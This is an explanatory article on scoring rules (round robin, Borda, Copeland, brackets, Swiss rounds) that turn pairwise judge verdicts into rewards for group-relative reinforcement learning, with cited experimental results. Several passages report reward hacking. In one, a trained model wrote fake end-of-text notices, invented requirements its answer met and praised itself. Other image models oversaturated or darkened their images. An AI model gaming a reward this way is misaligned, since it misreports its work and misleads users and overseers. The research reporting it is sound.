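# Round-robin, bracket and Borda-style rewards from pairwise judges in group-relative reinforcement learning

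## How verdicts on pairs of answers become a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes an answer to a prompt, an outside source gives the answer a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. In group-relative reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the adjustment depends on how each answer's reward compares with the rest. A program can often supply the reward for mathematics or code, but usually not for an essay or a holiday plan. For such tasks, researchers have used a second language model as a judge, which reads the answers two at a time and picks the better one. A scoring rule, taken from sport or voting theory, then turns these picks into one reward per answer.

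### The group and the advantage

The standard algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper about training a model to solve mathematics problems. GRPO begins by sampling a group of K answers, or rollouts, from the current model. A rollout may be a single text or the whole record of an agent's work, with its searches, tool calls and final answer. *DeepSeekMath* used K = 64; work with judge models tends to use 4 or 8. Each rollout i receives a reward r_i, and GRPO converts the rewards into advantages:

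$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}$$

A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the rollout, and a negative one lowers it. Advantages further from zero have a stronger effect. To keep the model from changing too much, training caps how much one update can gain by changing a token's probability and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

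Older methods train another network to predict the expected reward and compare each answer's reward with that prediction. GRPO uses the group mean instead, which saves memory. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, an answer's advantage then depends only on its value relative to the other answers in its group. Adding the same amount to every reward in the group, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, therefore leaves the advantages unchanged. Some researchers leave out the division by the standard deviation, which makes the scale of the rewards matter again. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses the reward minus the group mean.

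### Why some tasks need a judge

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can compare the model's answer with it and give a fixed reward for a match and none otherwise. Even this comparison can go wrong. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a checker built on an algebra library that treated "−4in" and "−4ni" as different answers because two symbols were in a different order.

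A travel plan has no answer key. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train agents on requests that combine a budget, time windows, travelling companions and personal tastes. Many itineraries can satisfy such a request, and choosing among them means weighing one merit against another. Research reports have the same problem. A program can match a short factual answer against a reference word for word, but Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tournament-GRPO* that a long report may draw on many sources and take many valid forms.

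A pointwise judge scores each answer on its own. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), for example, prompts its judge for a whole number from 0 to 100. A pairwise judge sees two answers to the same prompt and only has to pick the better one. Many researchers consider this easier than scoring, for both people and models.

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) provides some direct evidence that judge models are more accurate when they compare attempts than when they score them. It gave two judges descriptions of a simulated lander's attempts and checked their judgments against the true reward. Both were more accurate when comparing. One judge gave a score of 0 to 274 descriptions and a score of 9 to 731, so half of the pairs formed from its scores were ties. Accuracy was modest with either method, partly because the true reward, which was written by hand, included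 details missing from the goal given to the judges.

### What a pairwise judge returns

The simplest output from a judge is a verdict. The prompt in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) has the judge briefly explain its comparison, then name A, B or a tie. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* also requires a confidence rating and allows a tie only when the answers are indistinguishable.

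A verdict can also be a probability that the first answer is better, which a researcher can estimate by asking the judge the same question several times. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) samples four judgments for every pair, so three votes for the first answer give a probability of 0.75. Zhang and colleagues instead have their judge read both trajectories together and score each one, and the higher score wins the match.

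All of these judges can show position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a study of judges of generated images, found substantial inconsistency when the two candidates were swapped, particularly among smaller models. Shuffling the order spreads the bias evenly over many comparisons but leaves it in each one. Judging every pair in both orders can remove the bias from each pair. Suppose the judge would pick A over B with probability p if order had no effect, and that being placed first raises an answer's probability of being picked by b. The judge then picks A with probability p + b when A is first and p − b when B is first, and the average is p.

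Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to scores. Their judge reads each pair twice, once in each order, and they add up each trajectory's two scores, so both trajectories receive any fixed bonus for being shown first. Ou and colleagues collect half of their votes in each order. The bonus cancels exactly only if it is the same size in both orders. If a judge always picks the answer shown first, swapping the order turns every pair into a tie, which removes the bias but leaves no training signal.

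### The win matrix and three ways to score it

The verdicts on one group of K rollouts form a K × K win matrix. The entry w_ij is 1 if rollout i beat rollout j, 0 if it lost, and 1/2 if they tied. If the judge voted several times, w_ij is instead the share of votes that i received. The two entries for a pair, w_ij and w_ji, add up to 1, and the diagonal is empty because no rollout is compared with itself.

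The average of a row is the win rate, also known as the round-robin score:

$$\text{win rate}_i = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}$$

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2025), a method for training image generators, replaces the reward in the GRPO formula with this number and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) does the same for text.

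The judge awards exactly one point per pair, so the win rates in a group always average one half, however good or bad the answers are. (Liu and colleagues give this average as zero, but their formula counts 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, which makes it one half. It becomes zero after GRPO subtracts the mean.) The average reward therefore stays flat throughout training and doesn't show whether the model is improving, so Liu and colleagues track progress by comparing their model with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o.

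The Borda score, after the eighteenth-century French scholar Jean-Charles de Borda, is an answer's average probability of being preferred to an opponent from some stated source. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of voting theory for AI training, write it as

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim D}\,[P(y \succ y')]$$

where D is the distribution that supplies the opponents and P(y ≻ y') is the probability that y wins. If D gives equal weight to each of the K − 1 groupmates, and the entries of the win matrix are the probabilities, the Borda score is the win rate. If D covers everything the current model might write, the win rate is an estimate of the Borda score from K − 1 sampled opponents.

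An answer's Copeland score is the number of opponents it beats by majority vote, so a win by three votes to two counts as much as a win by five to nothing.

With a single firm verdict per pair, the Copeland and Borda scores give identical advantages in GRPO. Every entry is then 0 or 1, so an answer's Copeland score is the sum of its row, and its Borda score over the groupmates is that sum divided by K − 1. GRPO removes this constant factor when it divides by the standard deviation.

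Several votes per pair can pull the scores apart. Take three answers X, Y and Z and five votes on each pair. X beats Y by 3 to 2 and Z by 3 to 2, while Y beats Z by 5 to 0. X has won both of its matches, so the Copeland scores are 2, 1 and 0. The Borda scores are 0.6 for X, 0.7 for Y and 0.2 for Z, which puts Y first. In advantages the difference is large:

| Answer | Copeland score | Advantage | Borda score | Advantage |
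|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1.22 | 0.6 | 0.46 |
| Y | 1 | 0.00 | 0.7 | 0.93 |
| Z | 0 | −1.22 | 0.2 | −1.39 |

Halpern and colleagues describe the difference as one of values. Borda favours answers that do fairly well against many rivals, even when another answer would beat them directly. A reward's name does not reliably show which rule it follows. Ou and colleagues call their reward "Copeland-style", but their formula adds up the individual votes without first settling each pair by majority, so margins count and the result behaves like a Borda score. They also divide by all six pairs in a group of four, although each answer is in only three. An answer that wins every comparison therefore scores one half instead of 1, which makes no difference once GRPO has rescaled the rewards.

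### A group of four

Suppose a judge puts four answers in the order A, B, C, D and every verdict agrees with that order.

| | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | Win rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.34 |
| B | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.45 |
| C | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | −1.34 |

The mean is 1/2. The squared deviations from it are 1/4, 1/36, 1/36 and 1/4, which average 5/36, so the standard deviation is 0.373. Dividing the deviations of ±1/2 and ±1/6 by 0.373 gives advantages of ±1.34 and ±0.45. Averaging the squares over K − 1 instead of K, as some software does, gives a standard deviation of 0.430 and advantages of ±1.16 and ±0.39. *DeepSeekMath* does not specify which to use. Zhang and colleagues instead sort the rollouts and assign rewards in equal steps from 1 for the best to 0 for the worst, which gives the same four rewards.

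Nothing in the calculation depends on how far apart the answers are. Four nearly identical drafts receive these advantages if the judge puts them in order, and so do one excellent plan and three progressively worse ones. As long as there are no ties or cycles, the best of K answers always gets

$$\sqrt{\frac{3(K-1)}{K+1}}$$

which is 1.34 for K = 4, 1.53 for K = 8 and never more than 1.73.

Pointwise scores also lose some of this information, because dividing by the standard deviation stretches small gaps and shrinks large ones, but they keep the proportions between the gaps. Scores of 0.95, 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28 give advantages of 1.73, −0.54, −0.58 and −0.61, so one answer is pushed up and three are pushed down. Win rates for the same four answers give the second an advantage of 0.45, although it is hardly better than the last. Leaving out the division restores the size of the gaps for pointwise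 scores, but with win rates from firm verdicts the best answer is still 0.5 above the mean, however narrow its lead. Averaged votes preserve more of the gap size, because close pairs produce entries near one half.

The way ties are scored affects training. Halpern and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each side. The round-robin formula of Zhang and colleagues gives credit only for a strictly higher score, so a tie earns nothing. Suppose B and C tie in the group of four. With half points, their win rates are both 1/2 and their advantages are zero. With no credit for ties, both win rates fall to 1/3, and if win rates serve directly as rewards, the advantages are 1.61 for A, −0.23 for B and C, and −1.15 for D. Training then makes two middling answers less likely only because the judge could not separate them.

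A judge's verdicts can form a preference cycle, in which the judge picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. No ranking of the three answers agrees with all three verdicts.

### The number of comparisons, and the views that divide over it

A group of K rollouts contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for K = 4, 28 for K = 8 and 120 for K = 16. Judging each pair in both orders takes 56 calls for K = 8 and 240 for K = 16, while a pointwise judge would need 8 and 16. Repeated votes add more calls. Ou and colleagues collect four votes per pair, so scoring four answers takes 24 judgments. Liu and colleagues report that training with groups of eight rollouts took roughly six times as long with a pairwise judge as with a pointwise one on the same hardware, and they gave up larger experiments for that reason.

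Wang and colleagues think comparing every pair is worth the computation, because they find that win rates separate similar images more reliably than scores do. Zhang and colleagues think it takes too much computation for long agent trajectories. Like Yang and colleagues, they prefer brackets, which eliminate losing answers before they have been compared with all the others. A third view is that answers in the same group should not be compared with each other at all. *Think Before You Score* argues that when only some pairs are compared, an answer's reward depends on which others it was paired with. It uses pairs to train the reward model, which then scores each answer alone during reinforcement learning. Others compare every answer with one fixed reference answer, called the anchor.

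Cost is only part of the disagreement. A win rate depends on the other rollouts in the group, and Gao and colleagues prove that subtracting the group mean from such rewards changes the training objective. It is a separate question whether this does any harm when the rewards are win rates, whose total is fixed. A judge with cyclic preferences raises another question, since it gives training no consistent order to learn from. The views also differ on reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its reward without improving its answers. Wang and colleagues report that win rates substantially reduce it. But the model that Liu and colleagues trained on win rates from a reasoning judge learned to write fake end-of-text notices, invent requirements that its answer met, and praise itself at length.

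## The case for comparing every pair

Researchers who compare every pair argue that pointwise judges, which score answers one by one, barely separate similar answers. Once a model has learned the basics of a task, its answers to a prompt become much alike and get nearly the same score. Zhang and colleagues describe groups in which every score falls between 0.8 and 0.9. Training still favours some of these answers over others based on the small gaps between their scores, which may come more from the judge's inconsistency than from differences between the answers.

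### Noise in pointwise scores

Zhang and colleagues prefer brackets to the full round robin, but their evidence against pointwise scores supports both. They had the judge repeatedly score each trajectory that a model in training had produced for one query. One trajectory's scores varied across repetitions about as much as different trajectories' scores varied within a single repetition.

The real differences in quality were probably smaller still, because the spread within a round already includes the judge's noise. If the noise is independent of quality, the variances add up:

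$$\sigma^2_{\text{observed}} = \sigma^2_{\text{quality}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$$

If the noise has a standard deviation 80% as large as the observed spread, differences in quality account for only 36% of the variance, and if the two are equal, quality accounts for none. A single query isn't enough to tell how often the noise is this large, but it would help explain why GRPO with pointwise scores left the travel-planning agent no better than before reinforcement learning.

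Dividing by the standard deviation makes the problem worse. Scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give the same advantages as scores of 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86, so both groups carry equal weight in training. If the judge's scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, that error is less than a tenth of the first group's standard deviation but about nine tenths of the second's.

Wang and colleagues describe this in terms of the gradient, the direction and size of each training update. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, σ, so the whole gradient is multiplied by 1/σ, which grows as the scores get closer together. They use the term "illusory advantage" for the large training signal that results from a negligible difference in score.

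Wang and colleagues argue that clipping or shrinking the advantages only slows the model down, because it still learns to seek any increase in score, including those caused by the scoring model's flaws. They therefore want to replace the score with a comparison.

### What a win rate estimates

The positive argument for the round robin is statistical. GRPO samples all K rollouts independently from the current model, so a rollout's K − 1 groupmates are a random sample of what that model writes. If π is the current model, the expected win rate of a given rollout y_i is

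$$\mathbb{E}[\text{win rate}_i \mid y_i] = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\,[P(y_i \succ y')] = p_i$$

Here p_i is the rollout's Borda score against the current model. The win rate is an unbiased estimate of p_i, which means it is right on average but may be too high or too low in any one group.

More opponents make the estimate more precise. With one firm verdict per pair, its variance is

$$\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{K-1}$$

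For a middling rollout, with p_i = 1/2, the standard deviation is 0.50 with one opponent, 0.29 with three, 0.19 with seven and 0.13 with fifteen. Some of this error arises because a rollout may be compared with unusually strong or weak groupmates. The rest comes from the judge's randomness on a given pair. Extra opponents reduce both sources of error, while extra votes on the same pair reduce only the judge's randomness.

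In a round robin, each verdict also counts toward the scores of both rollouts in the pair. In a group of eight, 28 verdicts give every rollout seven opponents. Giving each rollout seven separate opponents from outside the group would take 56 verdicts and 56 additional answers. Shared opponents make the comparison within the group fairer, because one exceptional answer lowers the win rates of all the others.

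A trainer can get an unbiased estimate of p_i by matching each rollout with one random groupmate, though the estimate is much noisier than one from comparing every pair. A bracket is biased because a rollout that wins its first match then faces other winners, which are not a random sample of the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues accept this point, describing the round robin as theoretically unbiased and using it as the "gold standard" for judging schedules with fewer comparisons.

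The guarantee applies only to the raw win rate, whereas the advantage also depends on the group's standard deviation, which varies from sample to sample. More importantly, p_i measures what the judge prefers, so if the judge favors long answers, a larger round robin measures that preference more precisely.

### Win rates for image generators

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model. They trained it several times on the same 5,000 prompts, using groups of eight images that started from the same random noise, which tends to make the images similar and hard to distinguish by score. Some runs used pointwise scores from HPSv2, a model of human taste in images, alone or combined with CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its caption. Another used scores from UnifiedReward, a more general image judge. In the Pref-GRPO run, a related model, UnifiedReward-Think,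 compared the images in pairs, and each image's win rate became its reward.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | T2I-CompBench | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 48.17 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 59.31 | 46.77 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.81 | 64.85 | 49.18 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.62 | 67.28 | 50.20 | 6.31 |
| Pairwise win rate | 69.46 | 70.53 | 51.85 | 6.52 |

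The first three benchmarks measure whether images show what the prompt asks for. Pref-GRPO came first on all three. Its largest gains over UnifiedReward were in rendering written text (34.44 to 47.13) and in prompts that need logical reasoning (32.05 to 44.09). Its overall lead was 5.84 points on UniGenBench, which Wang and colleagues built themselves, but 3.25 on GenEval and 1.65 on T2I-CompBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the UniGenBench results, and it agreed with the majority of five human annotators on 83% of 400 test cases.

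The pointwise runs also showed reward hacking. With HPSv2, the reward kept rising, but image quality collapsed around step 160 as the colours became heavily oversaturated. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted more slowly towards an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2 gives more tightly clustered scores, so its earlier collapse fits the theory of illusory advantage, but two scoring models are too few to establish the link. Adding CLIP to HPSv2 reduced the hacking but did not eliminate it. Wang and colleagues saw neither oversaturation nor darkening in the Pref-GRPO images, even after prolonged training.

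The evidence on hacking comes mainly from looking at the images. Pref-GRPO did best on all four automatic measures of image quality, three of which were not used in training. But the HPSv2 run also beat the original model on all four, even though its images were oversaturated, so these measures can miss this kind of hacking.

Pref-GRPO changes both the judge and the way verdicts become rewards. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues trained another model on win rates calculated from UnifiedReward's pointwise scores, with the higher-scoring image winning each pair. This run used the same scorer as the ordinary UnifiedReward run, but the darkening was much weaker. They conclude that relative comparison is the main source of stability, and suggest that anyone with only a pointwise scorer convert its scores to win rates.

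A likely explanation for this result is that win rates limit outliers. In a group of eight, one unusual score can produce an advantage as high as 2.65, while a ranking without ties never gives more than 1.53. Wang and colleagues list larger reward variance as a benefit of win rates, but it cannot explain this result because GRPO rescales both kinds of reward, giving the advantages the same overall spread.

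The conversion improved the benchmark results much less. It raised UniGenBench from 63.62 to 64.32 and GenEval from 67.28 to 68.13. These gains are about an eighth and a quarter of Pref-GRPO's lead over UnifiedReward. The rest of the lead came with the switch to UnifiedReward-Think as the judge. That model compares images in pairs but also reasons before it answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of that remaining gain is due to comparison.

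Pref-GRPO also made more judge requests, 112 per training step in the timing test against 32 for pointwise scoring. With 112 requests, a pointwise judge could score each image three or four times, and averaging those scores would cut its random noise by nearly half. The count of 112 also matches one request per pair, which leaves no requests for judging the images in the opposite order.

The extra requests added little time because the judge could process many at once. Computing the rewards took 7 seconds per step instead of 3 for groups of eight, and 22 seconds instead of 5 for groups of sixteen. This is far below the sixfold increase in training time that Liu and colleagues reported with a reasoning judge for text.

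Wang and colleagues also reversed each verdict at random with a probability of 10%, and the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. The small drop is unsurprising, because random reversals change an expected win rate of w to 0.1 + 0.8w, which moves every image's expected win rate towards one half but keeps the images in the same order. A judge that makes the same kind of mistake every time would be a harder test.

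### Models that judge their own answers

Pref-GRPO needs a separate judge. In SERL, by Ou and colleagues, the model being trained casts all 24 votes on each group of four answers. Training uses only prompts, with no human labels or reference answers.

Because judges tend to favour longer answers, Ou and colleagues count a vote only if the winner's length is within 20% of the loser's. They then multiply the win by the loser's length divided by the winner's, so a winner that is 10% longer earns about 0.91 of a win. The length limit means that some comparisons in the round robin don't count. Under their formula, an answer more than 20% longer or shorter than each of the other three in its group earns nothing, even if the judge prefers it every time.

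The model also learns to judge. Once the votes have produced a ranking, each vote gets a reward of 1 if it favored the higher-ranked answer, −1 if it favored the lower-ranked one and 0 if the two tied. GRPO converts these rewards into advantages across all the votes, and the same update trains the model to write answers and to judge them.

Ou and colleagues applied this to Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers with those of a reference model. Qwen3-8B's win rate rose from 55.07% to 69.88%, or from 52.37% to 59.90% after correction for length. The much larger Qwen3-32B scored 62.16% with the correction. The gains came within a few dozen training steps. In separate training on news summaries and stories, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's output to the original model's in about 63% and 62% of comparisons,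 respectively.

The most informative comparison is with Online-DPO, which also had the model compare pairs of its own answers but trained directly on the preferred and rejected answers. Online-DPO reached 54.07% on length-corrected AlpacaEval. Against it, SERL won 55.17% of comparisons on summaries but only 50.50% on stories. Some of SERL's lead may come from its length rules and its training of the judge rather than from the number of pairs it compares.

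Ou and colleagues removed these parts one at a time. Without the reward for judging, the length-corrected AlpacaEval result fell to 54.50%. When they rewarded only the judging and not the answers, it was 51.47%, slightly below the untrained model. When they stopped swapping the order of the answers, the judge began to favour the second one, and the result was 54.01%. Without the length rules, summaries soon grew past 1,000 tokens, rather than about 600.

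A judge trained on its own consistency can earn the full reward despite a stable but mistaken preference, because its votes are graded against a ranking built from those same votes. For example, a judge that always prefers the more flattering answer would be perfectly consistent.

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes another self-judging method, in which a model being trained as a software-engineering agent compared pairs of its own successful attempts at a task. Every ten training steps, the researchers compared 200 of its verdicts with those of a separate model, Kimi K2.5. Agreement was generally around 0.6 to 0.7 on macro F1, a measure that gives each possible verdict equal weight and reaches 1 for perfect agreement. The judge became less reliable late in training, when agreement declined somewhat, but self-judging was still useful in this case because the agents continued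 to improve.

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with about a trillion parameters, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, that was trained partly on its own judgments. K2 writes answers to general prompts, and a critic version of K2 ranks them through pairwise evaluations against written criteria. Some criteria describe what a good assistant should do, and others aim to prevent reward hacking. The developers keep updating the critic with K2's attempts at tasks that a program can check, which they expect to improve its judgment on subjective tasks as well. K2 shows that pairwise self-ranking can work in training a very large model, but a ranking can be built from pairwise evaluations without comparing every pair.

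### Near-equal answers

A judge that must pick a winner will rank even near-equal answers. If its verdicts are firm, those answers get the same advantages as very different ones would. Wang and colleagues make a similar criticism of pointwise scores.

The harm this does depends on how the judge settles close calls. If it picks at random, each draft is as likely to come first as last, and the errors cancel out over many groups, so training is noisier but not misdirected. If it always favours the longer answer, the errors consistently push the model toward longer answers.

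One reply is to allow ties. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains small models to play characters in dialogue. The judge has to choose a winner, but it compares each pair in both orders. If the two verdicts differ, the method treats the pair as a tie and leaves both answers out of the update. If every pair ties, the prompt contributes nothing to training. This works well against pure position bias but less well against guessing, because a judge that picks at random will choose the same answer both times in half of cases.

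Cao and colleagues pair each answer with one random answer from its group to save judge calls, so their results support pairwise judgment more than the full round robin. With Qwen2.5-3B, pairwise rewards alone scored 4.97 for keeping to the character's style, compared with 4.88 for GRPO with pointwise scores. But the answers were slightly less varied than GRPO's, forming an average of 1.84 clusters when sorted by meaning, compared with 1.98 for GRPO and 3.28 for the untrained model.

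Their full method therefore adds a diversity reward. It represents each answer's meaning as a point in space and gives a higher reward to answers further from the centre of their subgroup, unless all of them are about equally far from it. This raised the number of clusters to 2.27 and left the style score almost unchanged at 4.99, but lowered a measure of general answer quality from 2.81 to 2.60.

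Another reply is to use several votes or a probability instead of one firm verdict. If a judge guesses at random between two equal answers, one vote always produces a clear winner. With four votes, the judge splits evenly 37.5% of the time, and the standard deviation of an answer's share of the votes falls from 0.50 to 0.25.

Soft verdicts don't solve the problem if GRPO then divides by the standard deviation. Four answers with win rates of 0.55, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.45 are nearly tied, but the division gives them advantages of 1.31, 0.53, −0.53 and −1.31, almost as large as those of four clearly ranked answers. Subtracting the mean without dividing leaves 0.05, 0.02, −0.02 and −0.05, so a near-tie has only a small effect on training.

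## The case for brackets and other partial schedules

A round robin collects more verdicts than a ranking needs. If the judge has picked A over B and B over C, its verdict on A and C is usually predictable. Eight answers can be ranked in 40,320 ways, and each verdict at best halves the number still possible, so a judge that never made mistakes could settle the order in 16 verdicts, while a round robin takes 28. For sixteen answers, the figures are about 45 and 120.

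The surplus verdicts help correct a judge's errors, but they take a lot of compute for agents. The judge that Zhang and colleagues use reads the reasoning, tool calls and final answer of both trajectories. Supporters of partial schedules would rather judge only the most useful pairs and use the saved compute elsewhere, for example on larger groups.

### One shared opponent

The simplest partial schedule compares every other rollout with the same member of the group, which takes K − 1 comparisons, or 7 for a group of eight. Zhang and colleagues generate this shared opponent, the anchor, by greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. They sample the other seven rollouts with more randomness so that these differ. The judge scores both rollouts in each match. Each sampled rollout keeps the score from its only match, the anchor gets the average of its seven scores,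 and sorting the eight scores gives the ranking.

The weakness is that the judge never compares the seven sampled rollouts with each other. If two of them clearly beat the anchor, their order depends on scores from separate matches, which brings back some of the problems of pointwise scoring. Zhang and colleagues concede that this schedule measures how far a rollout surpasses the anchor but misses small differences between the other rollouts.

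*Writing-Zero* (2025), which trains models for creative writing, instead picks a random rollout from the group as the shared opponent. Rollouts that beat it get a positive advantage, and those that lose get a negative one. All the rollouts come from the same model, so before judging, each is as likely to beat the opponent as to lose to it. The expected advantage is therefore zero, and the method leaves out GRPO's normalization.

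That average holds only over many groups. If the reference is the best of eight answers, the other seven lose, and training makes them all less likely, including the second best. If the reference is the worst, training makes the other seven more likely. These errors cancel out in the long run, but they add noise that subtracting the group mean would remove. Zhang and colleagues also object that a plain win or loss is too coarse a signal.

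### The knockout bracket

A knockout among K rollouts also takes K − 1 comparisons, because each match eliminates one rollout, but it arranges them in rounds. With eight rollouts, a random draw makes four pairs, the four winners play two semi-finals, and the two remaining rollouts play a final, for a total of seven matches.

The simplest reward is the number of matches won. The winner gets 3, the losing finalist 2, the two losing semi-finalists 1 each, and the four first-round losers 0. The mean of these rewards is 7/8 and their standard deviation is 1.053, so the advantages are 2.02 for the winner, 1.07 for the losing finalist, 0.12 for each losing semi-finalist and −0.83 for each first-round loser.

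Half of the group therefore receives the same negative advantage, regardless of quality. The random draw can make rewards unfair even with a perfect judge. The second-best answer has a 1/7 chance of meeting the best answer in round one, in which case it loses and gets −0.83, the same as the worst answer. The seventh-best answer has the same chance of meeting the worst answer, in which case it wins one match and gets 0.12.

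Averaging over all possible draws shows what the bracket rewards in the long run:

| True rank | Chance of losing in round one | Average advantage in the bracket | Advantage in a round robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.02 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 1/7 | 0.53 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 2/7 | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 3/7 | −0.18 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 4/7 | −0.40 | −0.22 |
| 6 | 5/7 | −0.56 | −0.65 |
| 7 | 6/7 | −0.70 | −1.09 |
| 8 | 1 | −0.83 | −1.53 |

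The bracket puts answers in the right order on average, but it mostly separates the winner from the rest. The gap between first and second is 1.49, against 0.44 in a round robin, while the gap between seventh and eighth is 0.14. A trainer who mainly wants to reinforce the best answer may not mind this, but one who also wants to discourage the worst answers loses much of the signal for doing so.

If the goal is only to find the best answer, a knockout does nearly as well as a fuller schedule. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) introduces a judge that reasons at length before picking one of two answers, with no ties allowed. To compare more than two answers, the paper uses either a knockout with random pairing or a fuller schedule scored with Elo ratings, which give more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. When choosing the best of eight solutions to mathematics problems, the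 larger version of the judge reached 90.0% accuracy with a knockout and 90.3% with Elo ratings. With eight votes per match, the figures were 90.4% and 90.5%.

For reinforcement learning, which needs a reward for every answer, *Reward Reasoning Model* uses Elo ratings. It draws four random opponents for each of the eight answers in a group, which makes 32 matches. A full round robin takes only 28, so sampling opponents saves judge calls only if the sample is small enough. The 32 matches also cover fewer pairs. If each answer's four opponents are all different, a given pair meets at least once with probability 1 − (3/7)², or about 82%, so the matches cover about 23 of the 28 pairs and repeat some of them.

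A seven-billion-parameter model trained on questions without reference answers improved steadily on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two tests of knowledge and reasoning. These results support pairwise rewards in general, but they don't show how well a model trained on knockout rewards would have done.

### Second chances and seeding

In double elimination, a rollout that loses once moves to a losers' bracket, and a second loss eliminates it. Seven of the eight rollouts must lose twice, so the schedule takes 14 matches, or 15 if the eventual winner also loses once. With a perfect judge, the second-best answer always finishes second, because it loses only to the best answer and beats every other answer it meets in the losers' bracket.

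A Swiss tournament eliminates no rollouts. In every round, it pairs rollouts that have the same record. Eight rollouts play three rounds of four matches, for a total of 12. One rollout finishes with three wins, three with two, three with one, and one with none. The Buchholz score breaks ties in favor of the rollout whose opponents won more matches. With a perfect judge, the second-best answer always finishes with two wins, no matter which round it meets the best answer in.

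Zhang and colleagues, who presented their method at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), prefer a single-elimination bracket that is seeded rather than randomly drawn. They first compare each rollout with the greedy anchor, as above, and seed the bracket by the resulting ranking. Seed 1 then meets seed 8, seed 2 meets seed 7, and so on. The top two seeds are in opposite halves, so they can meet only in the final.

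Each stage takes seven comparisons, for a total of 14. The anchor is also in the bracket, and it has already been compared with all the other responses, so the 14 comparisons cover at most 13 different pairs.

How far a rollout advances determines most of its final rank. Among rollouts that lost in the same round, the one with the higher average score across its matches ranks higher. The rank then becomes a reward:

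$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}_i}{K-1}$$

where the winner has rank 0 and the last rollout has rank K − 1. For eight rollouts, GRPO turns these rewards into the advantages in the last column of the table above. This avoids the four-way tie at the bottom of a plain bracket. The order of the first-round losers, however, rests on scores from matches against different opponents.

Seeding reduces the harm from an unlucky draw, but only if the first stage gets the order roughly right. Suppose it ranks the best answer first and the second-best last. The two then meet in the first round, and if the second-best answer loses, it can finish no higher than fifth, with an advantage of −0.22 instead of 1.09.

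The table below compares how much judging each schedule requires. The last column gives Zhang and colleagues' results from training the same model with each schedule, using groups of eight.

| Schedule | Comparisons, K = 8 | Comparisons, K = 16 | Mean win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared opponent (greedy anchor) | 7 | 15 | 27.8% |
| Swiss rounds | 12 | 32 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30 | 30.2% |
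| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 30 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 120 | 32.9% |

Judging each pair in both orders, as Zhang and colleagues do, doubles the number of judge calls in every row.

### What the schedules achieved in travel planning

The win rates in the table come from 250 travel requests. The agent began as Qwen3-8B-Base, which Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on 2,600 example trajectories and then trained by reinforcement learning with one of the schedules. Two judge models compared the trained agent's plans with plans from strong commercial models. The win rate is the share of non-tied comparisons that the agent won.

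Before reinforcement learning, the agent's win rate was 16.4%, and every schedule raised it by at least 11 points. The differences between schedules are smaller, and some are too small to interpret. With 250 test requests, a win rate near 30% has a standard error of about 3 points from the choice of requests alone. Variation between training runs adds to this error, and Zhang and colleagues report one figure per schedule, with no spread across repeated runs. The 0.4-point gap between the seeded bracket and the round robin is well within the error. Their conclusion that the seeded bracket does about as well as the round robin with half the comparisons is reasonable, but the data would also fit a real difference of several points in either direction.

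The same caution applies to the results for individual kinds of request, each of which had only 50 test cases. The seeded bracket beat the round robin on searches for nearby places (69.9% against 66.3%) and on one-day trips (34.9% against 32.1%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that seeding filters out noise and protects good candidates from unlucky early matches. Such protection wouldn't explain an advantage over a round robin, which has no unlucky draws.

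The table provides limited evidence for seeding because the two brackets differ in both their seeding and the number of defeats they allow. Double elimination used a random draw because seeding it would have exceeded the budget of about 2K comparisons. The table has no row for single elimination with a random draw, which would have isolated the effect of seeding.

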